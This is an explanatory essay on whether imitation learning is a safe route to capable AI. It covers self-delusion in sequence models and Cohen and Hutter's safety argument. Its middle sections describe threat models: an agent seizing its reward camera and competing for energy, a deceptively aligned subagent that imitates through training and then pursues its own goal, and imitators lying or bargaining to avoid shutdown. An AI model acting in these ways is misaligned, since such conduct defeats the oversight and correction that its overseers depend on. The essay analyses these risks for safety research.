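# Does self-delusion undermine imitation learning as a safe route to capable AI?

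## What is an imitator, and what does it not see?

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns to act by copying someone who already knows how. Engineers record a person driving, guiding a robot arm or answering questions in writing, and train the system to do what that person did in each situation. The usual alternative is to give the system a measure of success and let it work out how to score highly. Some AI safety researchers would rather build powerful systems by imitation, because an imitator has no score to push to extremes. But people act on what they know, and a recording of their actions rarely contains everything they knew.

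### Matching an action, or raising a reward

The *demonstrator* is the human or other agent whose recorded or live behaviour supplies the examples. An *imitator* learns the probability of the demonstrator's next action and acts as the demonstrator would. A *goal-directed agent* chooses actions by their expected effect on an objective, such as its total future reward.

Suppose a driver brakes at a junction. The imitator assigns probabilities to braking, steering and accelerating, and training penalises it according to the probability it gave to what the driver did. The standard penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.22 if the imitator gave braking 80%, and about 2.3 if it gave braking 10%. The penalty doesn't depend on whether braking was wise. Training adjusts the imitator to reduce the penalty over all the examples. Engineers call this *behavioural cloning*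 when the examples are a fixed set recorded beforehand.

In reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, the system acts, a person or a program scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The score doesn't measure whether a person would have acted the same way, so a system can earn a high score in ways no person would have used.

An imitator and a goal-directed system can look alike from the outside. An imitator of a chess grandmaster appears to play to win, because the grandmaster did. But it chooses moves by how likely the grandmaster would be to play them, while a goal-directed chess program chooses them by how likely they are to win. The difference shows in positions where the grandmaster would blunder, because a faithful imitator would blunder too.

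### From prediction to action

Most of the imitators that matter here are sequence models, which take in a series of symbols and return a probability for each possible next symbol. If the series records what a demonstrator did and what happened in response, the model can predict the demonstrator's next action from everything that came before. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes turning such a predictor into an actor by taking whatever action it predicts a capable agent would take. For example, a model that can predict a grandmaster's moves can play chess by making the moves it predicts.

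In practice the software draws an action at random according to the predicted probabilities and carries it out. The environment responds. The action and the response both join the record, and the model predicts the next action from the longer record. At every step the system draws from

P(next action | past actions, past observations),

which is the same quantity it would compute if it were watching a demonstrator. What has changed is the origin of the past actions. In the training data the demonstrator produced them. Now the model did, and nothing in the record marks the change.

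### How developers make a language-model agent

A language model is a sequence model whose symbols are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of general-purpose AI and its risks, describes how developers build one in stages. In pre-training, they feed the model an enormous amount of text and other data. A language model learns to predict each next token, and the result is a *base model*. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the base model further on chosen examples. In *RL fine-tuning*, they reward the model for desirable outputs and penalise it for undesirable ones. The reward can be based on human preferences between outputs or, in tasks such as mathematics and coding, on an automatic check of the answer.

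Developers' accounts from 2026 fit this order. The AI company Reflection, in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), describes a model that it pre-trained on 23.8 trillion tokens and later trained with a short phase of supervised fine-tuning, then four weeks of RL in which the model made over 100 million attempts at tasks. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a model for mathematics and web search, also puts supervised fine-tuning before RL. OpenAI, in its safety documentation for GPT-5.5, lists public internet data and material from human trainers among the model's data sources, and says its reasoning models learn to reason through RL.

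Pre-training is imitation on a vast scale. The demonstrators are the people who wrote the text, and each token they wrote is an action for the model to match. Supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning in the strict sense. *ZGCM-1*, for instance, applies the penalty only to the assistant's side of each example, so the model learns to match the assistant's actions and not the user's. RL fine-tuning is not imitation. In a typical programming task for Beam, the model receives a body of code and a description of the change to make, and it earns its reward if the result passes a set of tests, whether or not its steps match a programmer's.

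The stages are less distinct than this suggests. The demonstrator need not be human. Reflection took the examples for Beam's supervised fine-tuning from an earlier version of the model and kept only those that passed a filter for correctness and quality, so the examples had already been selected for success before the model copied them. Developers also use *distillation*, in which a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger teacher model. The student may pick up habits that the teacher acquired through reward.

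According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training (everything after the base model) and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. Reflection used supervised fine-tuning mainly to teach Beam the format of answers and tool calls and to give it a start in reasoning, and relied on RL to develop those abilities. So a current agent is an imitator that its developers have further trained for reward, and a pure imitator would be the same system before that reward training.

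### What the recordings leave out

*Hidden information* is anything that influenced the demonstrator's action but that the imitator does not see. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a trader with a non-public data source that shows whether a share is about to rise or fall. The trader buys before every rise, sells before every fall, and profits each time. The recordings contain the trades and profits but not the source, and the moments before a rise look exactly like the moments before a fall.

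If rises and falls are equally common, an imitator can learn from these recordings that the trader buys half the time and that a profit follows every trade, but it cannot learn when to buy. When it trades alone, it buys and sells at random and loses about half the time, even though its training data contain no losses. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because none of them would include the source.

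Text leaves out information in the same way. Someone who writes about a research paper has usually read it and takes the author's name from the first page. Douglas and colleagues imagine a language model that has to answer a question about a paper but is uncertain who wrote it. The model guesses "Maxwell". It then predicts its next words from text that includes this name, and in its training text, a name in that position mostly came from a writer who knew who the author was. The model can therefore easily continue as if Maxwell were known to be the author.

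Besides documents, the missing information can include a writer's intention and emotional state. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Shaking the foundations*, a report from the AI laboratory DeepMind, and add that developers may not even know what is missing. The amount of missing information varies widely. In chess, both players can see the whole position. In many other domains, the observations are rich enough to reveal what the demonstrator was doing and why, so an imitator loses little.

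### Seeing someone act, and acting oneself

Someone who watches the trader buy learns that the price is about to rise, because of what caused the trader to buy. If they make the same purchase themselves on the toss of a coin, they learn nothing about the price from having bought, because the coin toss caused the purchase.

*Conditioning* on an event means using it as evidence to update one's beliefs, including beliefs about what caused it. *Intervening* means setting an action from outside, so that it carries no information about its usual causes. An action a set this way is written do(a). The consequences of an intervention are still good evidence. If the coin-tosser buys and then makes a profit, the profit shows that the share was about to rise.

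Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, illustrate the difference with a statistician modelling a series of numbers. She observes the first number, updates her model, and uses it to guess the second. She would never treat that guess as new data, since it came from her own model and only reflects what she already believed. Now suppose the source of the numbers receives her guess and produces a third number that depends on it. The third number is real evidence about the source. She needs to know what she guessed to interpret it, but the guess itself is still not evidence about the source.

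The brain seems to keep track of its own actions in a similar way. Ortega and colleagues note that when the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the sensory system, which can then distinguish the body's own movements from things that happen to the body. One hypothesis is that this is why people cannot tickle themselves.

*Self-delusion*, also called auto-suggestive delusion, occurs when a system treats its own generated action as evidence about hidden information. An ordinary sequence model is susceptible because it records every past action as a plain symbol, without marking who produced it.

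### Where the problem came from

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, then at Cambridge, encountered the problem well before large language models existed. In *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009), they considered a designer who has several ready-made controllers for a machine, each suited to one possible environment, but does not know which environment the machine will face. Bayesian inference is a natural method for this problem. It gives each possible environment a weight, then raises or lowers that weight according to how well the environment accounts for what has happened so far. This is the best solution for a machine that only watches. Ortega and Braun showed that it fails once the machine acts, because the machine's own choice of action then raises the weight of the environments in which that action would have been right.

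Their remedy, the Bayesian control rule, treats past actions as interventions and changes the weights only when a new observation arrives. *Convergence of Bayesian Control Rule* (2010) describes the aim as predicting observations, which are effects, given actions, which are causes, rather than predicting both in the same way.

In 2021 Ortega, by then at DeepMind, and eighteen co-authors applied the argument to large sequence models. They open with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food assistant says the menu has cheeseburgers, repeats the customer's correction that it has tacos, and then says cheeseburgers again when next asked. Imitation appealed to them because, if it worked in general, developers could build widely capable agents from demonstrations alone, without the expense of training for reward. They concluded that imitation does not work under the same broad conditions as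 prediction because of hidden information.

That conclusion also matters for safety, because the case for imitation assumes that an imitator will do what its demonstrator would have done. One question is whether hidden information undermines that case or only makes imitators less competent. The other is about RL fine-tuning, which nearly every current agent has undergone. Douglas and colleagues argue that training a model further on its own actions removes the delusion, and they count RL from human feedback among the methods that do so. But RL also reintroduces a reward to pursue, which imitation was supposed to avoid, so it may correct the imitator's beliefs and still leave its users less safe.

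## Why might an imitator of humans be safer than an agent with a goal?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. They base their argument on the fact that no human has ever gained control over all the others. They conclude that regulators can treat such a system differently from one that plans over the long term.

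### A takeover would be a bad imitation

No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die. An imitator that did both would be an extremely poor imitation and easy to tell from a human, whereas training pushes imitators towards behaviour that nobody could distinguish from a person's. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts extinction from an imitator should carefully defend every step in the prediction.

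This push is stronger the more probability the imitator gives to actions no person takes, because that probability is missing from the actions people do take. If the imitator gives such actions 10% of its probability, the extra training penalty is about 0.1 at every step, and training will remove the error. If it gives them one part in a billion, the extra penalty is about a billionth, which has almost no effect on training. Rare slips of that kind are not much of a threat by themselves, because a takeover would need a long series of coordinated actions. The more serious possibility is that the imitator departs systematically from human behaviour only in circumstances missing from the training data, where training cannot penalise it.

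The safety claim is also limited. Cohen and Hutter argue only that a faithful imitator of humans would not take over the world and end the human species. If it imitated people who commit fraud and start wars, it could still help to do both.

One weakness of the historical premise is that no one has ever been able to take control of humanity, so we have no record of what people do when they can. Some would surely do it. This hardly matters if imitators stay roughly as capable as people, since they couldn't take control either. If they become much more capable, the argument has to rest on the other premise, that very few people would want everyone dead. That premise is much harder to dispute, but it doesn't rule out tyranny.

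### What a long-term planner has reason to do

Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with agents trained to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. The contrast relies on *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022), which considers an agent that learns its goal from what it observes. Its designers send a large reward when they are satisfied with something in the world. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

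The Conversation article *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* illustrates the problem with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and the agent receives the number in the camera's image as its reward. So far, the reward has always matched both the number on the box and the one in the image. An agent without strong built-in assumptions should consider it possible that either one determines its future reward.

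The best action depends on which of the two possibilities is true, so a rational agent has reason to test them if the test takes little effort. It can put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. It then receives the number on the paper, which is evidence that the number it receives depends on the camera's image, so it acts to keep a 1 in front of the camera forever.

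This would endanger people because the agent can always make the camera a little safer from things that could damage it, such as asteroids or humans trying to take back the box. More energy always allows more protection, so the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. This conclusion depends on several assumptions, including that an agent can gain that much power and that a sufficiently advanced one would defeat humans.

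Critics argue that reward changes an agent's behaviour during training, but the trained agent need not seek reward for its own sake. Similarly, a person may refuse a drug they know would feel better than anything they have ever done, because taking it would change what they care about. Defenders reply that the analysis doesn't depend on the agent's ultimate motives. If an agent acts to raise its reward, for whatever reason, then controlling the camera helps it do so. This reply doesn't settle how often training produces agents that act this way, which is an empirical question.

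An imitator has no similar reason to run the paper experiment, because it does not choose its actions based on any future score. Still, in 2022 Cohen, Hutter and Osborne did not regard imitation as an obvious solution, but listed it among five recent approaches to avoiding the problem and discussed their concerns with each.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

The argument so far assumes a good imitator, but a new one makes mistakes, and these may matter. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed an imitator that starts out ignorant and learns while it acts, and they proved limits on what can go wrong in the meantime.

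Earlier theory assumed that the environment restarts. A driving program in a simulator, for example, gets a new car after every crash, so it can learn from any number of crashes. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption. Their imitator's environment never restarts, so a single mistake can change everything that follows, but the imitator can ask the demonstrator to take over at any step.

The imitator begins with a collection of candidate *policies*, which are rules that assign a probability to each action given the history of actions and observations. Each candidate is a hypothesis about how the demonstrator behaves, and has a starting weight that expresses how plausible it is. The collection could contain every computer program of a certain speed, with shorter programs weighted more heavily. This weighted collection is a *Bayesian mixture*. Ortega and Braun also used one for control, but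 their hypotheses were about the environment.

Whenever the demonstrator chooses an action, the imitator multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to that action. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

Next it ranks the candidates by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. Suppose α is 0.2 and three candidates have weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. It keeps the first two, because 30 is a third of 90, and drops the third, because 10 is only a tenth of 100.

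The imitator now gives each action the *lowest* probability that any remaining candidate gives it. For a driver at a junction, the result might look like this:

| Action | Candidate with weight 60% | Candidate with weight 30% | Imitator acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Steer | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| Accelerate | 5% | 30% | 5% |

The last column adds up to 75%, and with the remaining 25% probability the imitator defers to the demonstrator. If the candidates gave identical probabilities, the column would add up to 100% and the imitator would never defer. The more the candidates disagree, the more often it defers, and the demonstrator's choices tend to settle the disagreement. If the demonstrator takes over here and accelerates, the second candidate's weight grows sixfold relative to the first's, because the second gave accelerating six times the probability that the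 first did.

Cohen and colleagues tried the method on an invented travel agency. An employee recommends restaurants to three clients by setting four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Each client has preferred frequencies for the features and leaves once the recommendations clearly fail to match them. The imitator had about half a million candidate policies and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. At one point, the candidates it was considering gave a particular recommendation probabilities between 11% and 44%, so it used the lowest, 11%.

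Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left. About 12,300 steps per run would have required a recommendation, given how often clients make requests in this setup, so the employee had to make roughly 4% of the recommendations. This is a good result for a very easy case, in which the employee's true policy was among the candidates and the clients' requests did not depend on earlier recommendations.

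### What the theorems guarantee

When the imitator acts alone, it gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of the candidate demonstrators it treats as plausible. If the true demonstrator is among those candidates, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would, so an action the demonstrator would never take gets a probability of zero.

Queries add a little to this. If the second candidate in the table is the true demonstrator, there is a 60% chance that the imitator acts alone and brakes, and a 15% chance (25% of 60%) that the demonstrator takes over and brakes. The total is 75%, or 1.25 times the demonstrator's 60%. In general, if θ is the probability of a query at a given step, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator.

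These factors multiply over time, so the guarantee depends on θ shrinking. Cohen and colleagues prove that it does. If w is the starting weight of the true demonstrator and |A| is the number of available actions, then

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ s, where s = |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

The sum is finite even over an endless run, so queries must become rare, although they may never stop. The expected number of queries in the first t steps is therefore at most s^(1/3) × t^(2/3). The resulting limit on the average query rate falls slowly, halving each time the run becomes eight times as long.

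The main safety result concerns any bad event B within the first t steps. Let p be its probability if the demonstrator had acted the whole time, and let E be the condition that the true demonstrator always stays among the candidates taken seriously. Writing x for t²s/(27p), and using natural logarithms,

P(B and E, under the imitator) ≤ t²s / [log x − 3 log log(1 + x^(1/3))]³.

The bound on the right approaches zero as p does, so an event that would have been extremely unlikely under the demonstrator is also unlikely under the imitator. The result is relevant to catastrophes because it holds however bad B is, whereas earlier theory assumed that losses could not exceed some maximum.

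The limit is very loose, however. Once p is small enough to dominate the formula, squaring it, say from one in a billion to one in a billion billion, only cuts the limit to about an eighth. The constant s can also be enormous. With the α from the travel agency, it exceeds 10⁴², so the formula gives a limit below 100% only for events with p below e^(−10¹⁴), a decimal with more than 40 trillion zeros after the point. The imitator did far better in the experiment than the theorem guarantees. For a real system, the formula guarantees almost nothing except about things the demonstrator would never do or cause.

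Condition E can fail too. Cohen and colleagues show that it holds with probability at least 1 − α/w. If α is a thousandth of w, there is up to a 0.1% chance that the imitator at some point drops the true demonstrator from the models it considers, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing. A smaller α reduces this risk but increases s in proportion to 1/α³.

The proofs also assume that the true demonstrator is exactly one of the candidates. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, since no computer model matches a person perfectly. They suggest that a close approximation to the demonstrator might be enough, but do not prove it. They also acknowledge that they have no general advice on estimating w, which a designer needs to choose α.

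### What the demonstrator sees, and what counts as evidence

The theorem assumes that every policy, including the demonstrator's, takes the same history as its input: the past actions, the past observations and a record of who chose each action. The demonstrator may act randomly, but has no private information beyond this history. The theorem therefore does not cover an imitator of the trader with advance knowledge of share prices, because that knowledge is private information.

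The algorithm also does not treat its own actions as evidence about the demonstrator. It changes the candidates' weights only at steps where the demonstrator chose the action, so if the imitator brakes on its own, no candidate gains or loses weight. Observations do not change the weights either, because the candidates are hypotheses about the demonstrator, not the environment.

The algorithm doesn't treat the imitator's own actions as evidence about which policy the demonstrator follows. But those actions remain in the history that every candidate policy uses to predict the next action, so a candidate can still predict as if the demonstrator had chosen them for good reason.

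The theorem about bad events requires the true demonstrator to ignore the record of who acted. Cohen and colleagues call such a demonstrator *fair*, and they require the environment to be fair too. If a passenger reacted differently after learning that a machine had chosen to brake, events could diverge even if the machine braked exactly when the driver would have.

### Could a copy of human planning lose its human limits?

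People plan, so an imitator of people presumably has to learn something about planning. Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, that this could be dangerous. Training favours simple explanations of the data, so a flexible model trained on human decisions should come close to the planning process behind them, but it probably won't match it exactly. A human might plan only a certain distance ahead, or have goals that can be fully satisfied. The model might learn a version of the process without those limits, which would make it a powerful planner with a goal, even though its designers trained it only to imitate.

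Cohen and Hutter reply that the data would rule this version out. A planner without limits would seek control over humanity to secure almost any goal, and no human in the data does so. Even very thorough human work, such as spending hours on the wording of a paper, looks nothing like that. A model might still predict human-like actions in most situations and optimal ones in a few. But that is a more complicated explanation of the whole dataset, so a preference for simplicity counts against it.

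Suppose a Bayesian mixture initially gives the limitless planner a thousand times as much weight as the human-like one because it is simpler. If the limitless planner assigns half as much probability as the human-like one to each choice the human actually makes, ten decisions cancel its advantage, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. But only decisions on which the two planners' predictions differ change their relative weights. Flight-booking data would rule out the limitless planner only if that planner would have acted differently from the human while booking flights. Cohen and Hutter's reply depends on the claim that it would, because seeking control is useful for nearly everything.

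Neural networks do not keep explicit lists of hypotheses, so the process is less orderly in them. A network might suddenly acquire a general ability to plan and learn the limits of human planning only later. If it is learning from recordings, nobody carries out its predictions in the meantime, so the danger arises only if its developers stop training and deploy it before it has learned those limits. An imitator that learns while acting would not have this protection, unless it asked for help as often as the one Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed.

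Krueger was very uncertain about the problem and listed several reasons why it might not matter, including that errors in imitation might be harmless and that designers could choose models that are bad at planning. He also noted that a human may base a decision on context, and that the solution may look very different without it. This hidden context complicates Cohen and Hutter's reply. They assume that the best explanation of the data is human-like, but when the reasons for an action are missing from the data, the model has to explain the action some other way.

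### Could a hidden planner pass as an imitator?

A more elaborate worry is that a network could contain a planner that imitates humans only as long as it needs to. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility, *deceptive alignment*, in 2019, and Cohen and Hutter restate it for imitators. Part of the network could be a *subagent*, a component with a goal of its own and an accurate model of its situation. If it predicted human actions correctly throughout training, there would be no errors to prompt a change to its *parameters*, the numbers that determine its behaviour. After deployment, it would pursue its goal. Until then it would behave exactly like an honest imitator, so no one could tell the two apart from the training data.

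Cohen and Hutter point out that the 2019 paper is about reinforcement learning agents, and that its conclusions don't automatically apply to a different kind of training. They then question whether the subagent would have the beliefs that the story requires. A component of an imitator survives training only if it helps predict human actions. That requires a model of people and the world, but not one in which the component's own outputs affect the world after the current prediction. It has never observed such an effect, and the simpler assumption is that its outputs matter only within the computation that produces the prediction.

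They also argue that the subagent could not protect itself. To pass as human, the network must contain a part that works out what a human would do. During training, the subagent can help only by approving that part's output every time, which a fixed "yes" would do just as well. The parameters that implement the subagent's goals and plans don't improve the predictions, so training would tend to repurpose them and the subagent would degrade.

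The point about wasted parameters is the stronger of the two, but Cohen and Hutter concede that it is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. In some designs, the same parameters could serve both the subagent and the part that imitates humans. Cohen and Hutter expect similar pressure in that case, since a network gradually loses a skill it stops using.

The argument about beliefs is harder to apply to language models. Human writing describes neural networks, training and deployment in detail, so a good imitator of it would have to represent these facts. Cohen and Hutter can answer that knowing about networks in general is different from treating one's own outputs as actions that affect the world. Whether a system treats its outputs this way seems to depend on its training. Learning from the results of its actions would encourage it to do so, but a pure imitator of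 recordings gets no such feedback.

Cohen and Hutter also reject two arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The first is that a predictor needs a goal-directed part to steer its attention, and the second is that the ability to simulate human reasoning about means and ends would take over the system. They reject Paul Christiano's argument that a predictor might come to believe that distant intelligent beings are broadcasting its data, and Gwern Branwen's scenario in which an imitator continues a story about a superintelligent AI by becoming the story's main character.

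### What if the human drives are the problem?

Even an imitator that succeeds in being human-like may be unsafe, because people are not especially safe. They resist death, compete for status and lie when it helps them, and an imitator has to predict all of this behaviour. If its operators say they are about to shut it down, the most human response may be to plead, bargain or lie, and the imitator would produce that response even if it had never been rewarded for staying in operation.

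Human drives come with limits. Most people who receive ten million dollars do not risk it for a chance at ten trillion. People also care about their families, want others to think well of them, and usually gain power slowly enough for others to react. A faithful imitator would copy these restraints along with the drives. A goal-directed agent would instead preserve itself because it can't collect reward once someone has switched it off. That reason does not weaken once the agent is comfortably secure, and a more competent agent can act on it more effectively.

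But an imitator's circumstances may be unlike those of any person. Software runs in many copies, all with the same inclinations and possibly faster than a human thinks. Societies restrain ambitious people partly because other people, with other interests, oppose them. A million copies of one ambitious person would lack that check, and no recording shows what a person does in such a position. The theorem of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda doesn't rule out harm here, because it compares the imitator with the demonstrator and not with a standard of good behaviour. If the demonstrator would seize power with a probability of 5% in the same circumstances, the imitator may do the same.

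The choice of demonstrator therefore matters a lot. A base model imitates everyone whose writing is in its training data, including people its developers would never hire. Fine-tuning on the work of selected people narrows the range, but their behavior in ordinary jobs reveals little about how they would use extraordinary power. This objection would defeat a broader claim that imitators are safe, but it leaves Cohen and Hutter's conclusion about extinction largely intact, since even ambitious people rarely want everyone dead.

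### Can an imitator outperform the people it imitates?

The oldest complaint about imitation is that training doesn't optimize an imitator to outperform its demonstrator. For example, recordings of doctors don't show how to cure a disease that no doctor can cure.

An imitator of humans can still be more capable than any one of them. It can work through the night, run in thousands of copies and combine the skills of different people. It can also improve on its demonstrators by discarding their errors. Suppose that many chess players each find the best move 60% of the time and otherwise choose among several bad ones. A system that always plays the most probable move would find the best one every time. But it would no longer be playing as any of the players would, and the safety argument applies less directly to a system the further it departs from the people it imitates.

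Long projects are harder to imitate because people keep learning as they work. A mathematician who spends two years on a problem ends up with ideas that nobody had at the start. A system that imitates this would have to learn as the mathematician does, and recordings of finished work may not teach it how. An imitator with fixed parameters can at best copy what the mathematician does within the stretch of history it takes as input.

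This limit supports the safety case, because an imitator only about as capable as a person is unlikely to overpower humanity. It also explains why developers such as Reflection follow imitation with reinforcement learning. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) examines a common compromise, in which a model is trained for reward but penalised for behaving too differently from the imitator it started as.

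## How does an imitator come to treat its own actions as evidence?

An ordinary sequence model becomes deluded because it learns well in training what a demonstrator's actions reveal about the hidden information. When the model acts alone, it applies the same knowledge to actions it chose itself. Ortega and colleagues derive this mistake from a two-box game small enough to work through in full.

### The prize and the frog

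One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. Someone tells an expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. Recordings of the expert show which box was opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

Call the location of the prize θ (theta), the opened box a, and its contents o. Three probabilities describe the game:

P(θ = 1) = P(θ = 2) = 1/2

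P(a | θ) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise

P(o = prize | θ, a) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise

Suppose first that the imitator only watches. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. The expert then opens box 1, and Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1.

The imitator predicts a prize with certainty, and it is right.

Now the expert leaves and the imitator has to open a box. It draws one at random from the same 50:50 prediction and gets box 1. The record looks exactly as it would if the expert had opened box 1, so the imitator makes the same calculation and again predicts a prize with certainty. It would have been just as certain after opening box 2, but the true chance of a prize is 1/2 in either case.

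The imitator's mistake is in the prediction it makes after choosing. The choice itself is fine, since nobody who doesn't know the location can win more than half the time. The wrong prediction does no harm in a game that ends after one move, but in a longer task the imitator's next action depends on it.

Treating the action as an intervention removes the mistake. The imitator chose without knowing θ, so its choice says nothing about θ, and

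P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = 1/2

P(o = prize | do(a = 1)) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2.

This result depends on the prize being placed before the player chooses. If the host waited for the player to choose and then put the prize in the chosen box, the player could rightly be certain of winning. Ortega and colleagues therefore stress that working out the effect of an intervention requires knowing the causal structure, which a list of actions and outcomes alone doesn't supply.

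### One factor too many

The difference is easiest to see in the imitator's beliefs about θ after it has acted and seen the result. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the values for the different θ must still be rescaled to sum to 1.

Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × **P(a | θ)** × P(o | θ, a)

Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The two formulas differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have taken this action if the hidden information were θ. The factor belongs in the calculation only when the expert acted, because θ had no influence on the imitator's choice. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, derive the same pair of formulas for tasks with many steps. Conditioning then includes the factor once for every past action, so a long record can contain a great deal of false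 evidence.

If the imitator opens box 1 and finds the frog, intervening leads to the correct conclusion that the prize is in box 2. Conditioning gives no answer, because both possibilities get a probability of zero. The expert would never have opened box 1 if the prize were in box 2, and box 1 couldn't contain a frog if it held the prize. A real neural network would still output some prediction, but its training data has no recordings of a frog to guide it. To see how a deluded imitator responds to evidence that it chose wrong, we need a game in which the expert sometimes fails.

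### A failure that raises confidence

Ortega and colleagues use a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among several slot-machine arms, each with a fixed probability of paying out. Their version has five arms. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the other four pay out 25% of the time. The expert knows which arm is best but plays imperfectly, pulling it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. An imitator that doesn't know which arm is best then plays alone for 20 rounds.

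At first the imitator gives each arm a 20% chance of being the best, and it pulls each with 20% probability. Suppose it pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. The figures below are calculated from the probabilities above.

| After one failed pull of arm 3 | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Unscaled weight of "arm 3 is best" | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03 | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 |
| Unscaled weight of each other arm | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015 | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 |
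| Probability that arm 3 is best | 0.03 / 0.09 = 1/3 | 0.05 / 0.65 = 1/13 |
| Probability of pulling arm 3 next | 27% | 14% |

The failure is evidence against arm 3, so the intervening imitator becomes less likely to pull it again, but the conditioning imitator becomes more likely to. Its own pull multiplies the odds that arm 3 is best, relative to any other arm, by six, because an expert is six times as likely to pull the best arm as any particular other one. The failure divides those odds by only three. The conditioning imitator therefore becomes more confident in whichever arm it pulls, since the odds double after a failure and rise eighteenfold after a success.

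Ortega and colleagues print three sample runs each for the conditioning and intervening imitators, and arm 1 is the best arm in all of them. One conditioning imitator got a lucky payout from arm 3 in the first round, tried arm 4 once, and then pulled arm 3 for the remaining 18 rounds, although arm 3 paid only five times in 19 pulls. Another settled on arm 2 and pulled it in nine of the last ten rounds. The third settled on arm 1, so a deluded imitator can also find the best arm by luck. The intervening imitators each tried at least four arms and pulled arm 1 eight or nine times in the last ten rounds.

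These runs are better as illustrations than as measurements. An imitator that followed the stated probabilities would have at most a 60% chance of pulling any particular arm in each round, so its chance of pulling the same arm in 18 given rounds would be only about one in ten thousand. The printed runs may come from a slightly different set-up.

### How a false belief sustains itself

The imitator keeps receiving accurate rewards, but they may never correct it, because it keeps receiving the false evidence too.

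Suppose that arm 1 is best but the imitator has become almost certain that arm 3 is. It now behaves like an expert who knows that arm 3 is best, pulling arm 3 with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. We can measure its confidence by the natural logarithm of the odds that arm 3, rather than arm 1, is best, in units called *nats*. A gain of about 0.69 nats doubles the odds.

Each pull of arm 3 adds ln 6, or about 1.79 nats, and each pull of arm 1 subtracts the same amount. Pulls of the other arms make no difference, so the imitator's own actions add (0.6 − 0.1) × 1.79 ≈ 0.90 nats per round on average.

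The rewards have the opposite effect and weaken the false belief on average. A reward from arm 3 adds ln 3, or about 1.10 nats, of evidence for the belief, and a failure subtracts the same amount. Arm 3 actually gives a reward only 25% of the time, so each pull subtracts an average of 0.55 nats. A pull of arm 1 also subtracts 0.55 nats on average, because arm 1 gives a reward more often than the imitator expects. The imitator pulls one of these two arms in 70% of rounds, so the rewards subtract an average of about 0.38 nats per round.

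The false belief gains a net 0.51 nats or so per round, which raises its odds by roughly two thirds. If the imitator treated its actions as interventions, it would update only on the rewards, and the same belief would lose 0.38 nats per round, lowering its odds by about a third. Individual runs vary by chance, and a few early failures can still correct a weak delusion.

More informative rewards can reverse the result. If the best arm gave a reward 90% of the time and the others 10%, the rewards would subtract about 1.23 nats of evidence per round, more than the 0.90 that the actions add, and the delusion would disappear. The two effects balance when the reward rates are about 86% and 14%.

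Swamy and colleagues found sharp thresholds of this kind in simulation. They used a five-armed bandit, varied the expert's error rate and the noise in the feedback, and ran 100 trials of 2,000 steps. A small change in either could make the conditioning learner go from matching the expert to doing much worse. In one such setting, the learner started with a random arm and kept pulling it, so it succeeded about one time in five, no better than chance. The intervening learner matched the expert in every setting where the feedback carried any information.

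They also found that a less reliable expert made the conditioning learner safer. This is because, in the formulas, the expert's actions depend less on θ when it errs more often, so each of the imitator's own actions can supply less false evidence.

### When the delusion disappears

Self-delusion requires information that is hidden from the imitator and affects the demonstrator's actions. If someone shows the imitator where the prize is, conditioning and intervening give the same prediction, because the choice of box adds nothing to what the imitator already knows about θ. The delusion also disappears if the demonstrator ignores the hidden information, because P(a | θ) is then the same for every θ and cancels out when the imitator rescales its beliefs.

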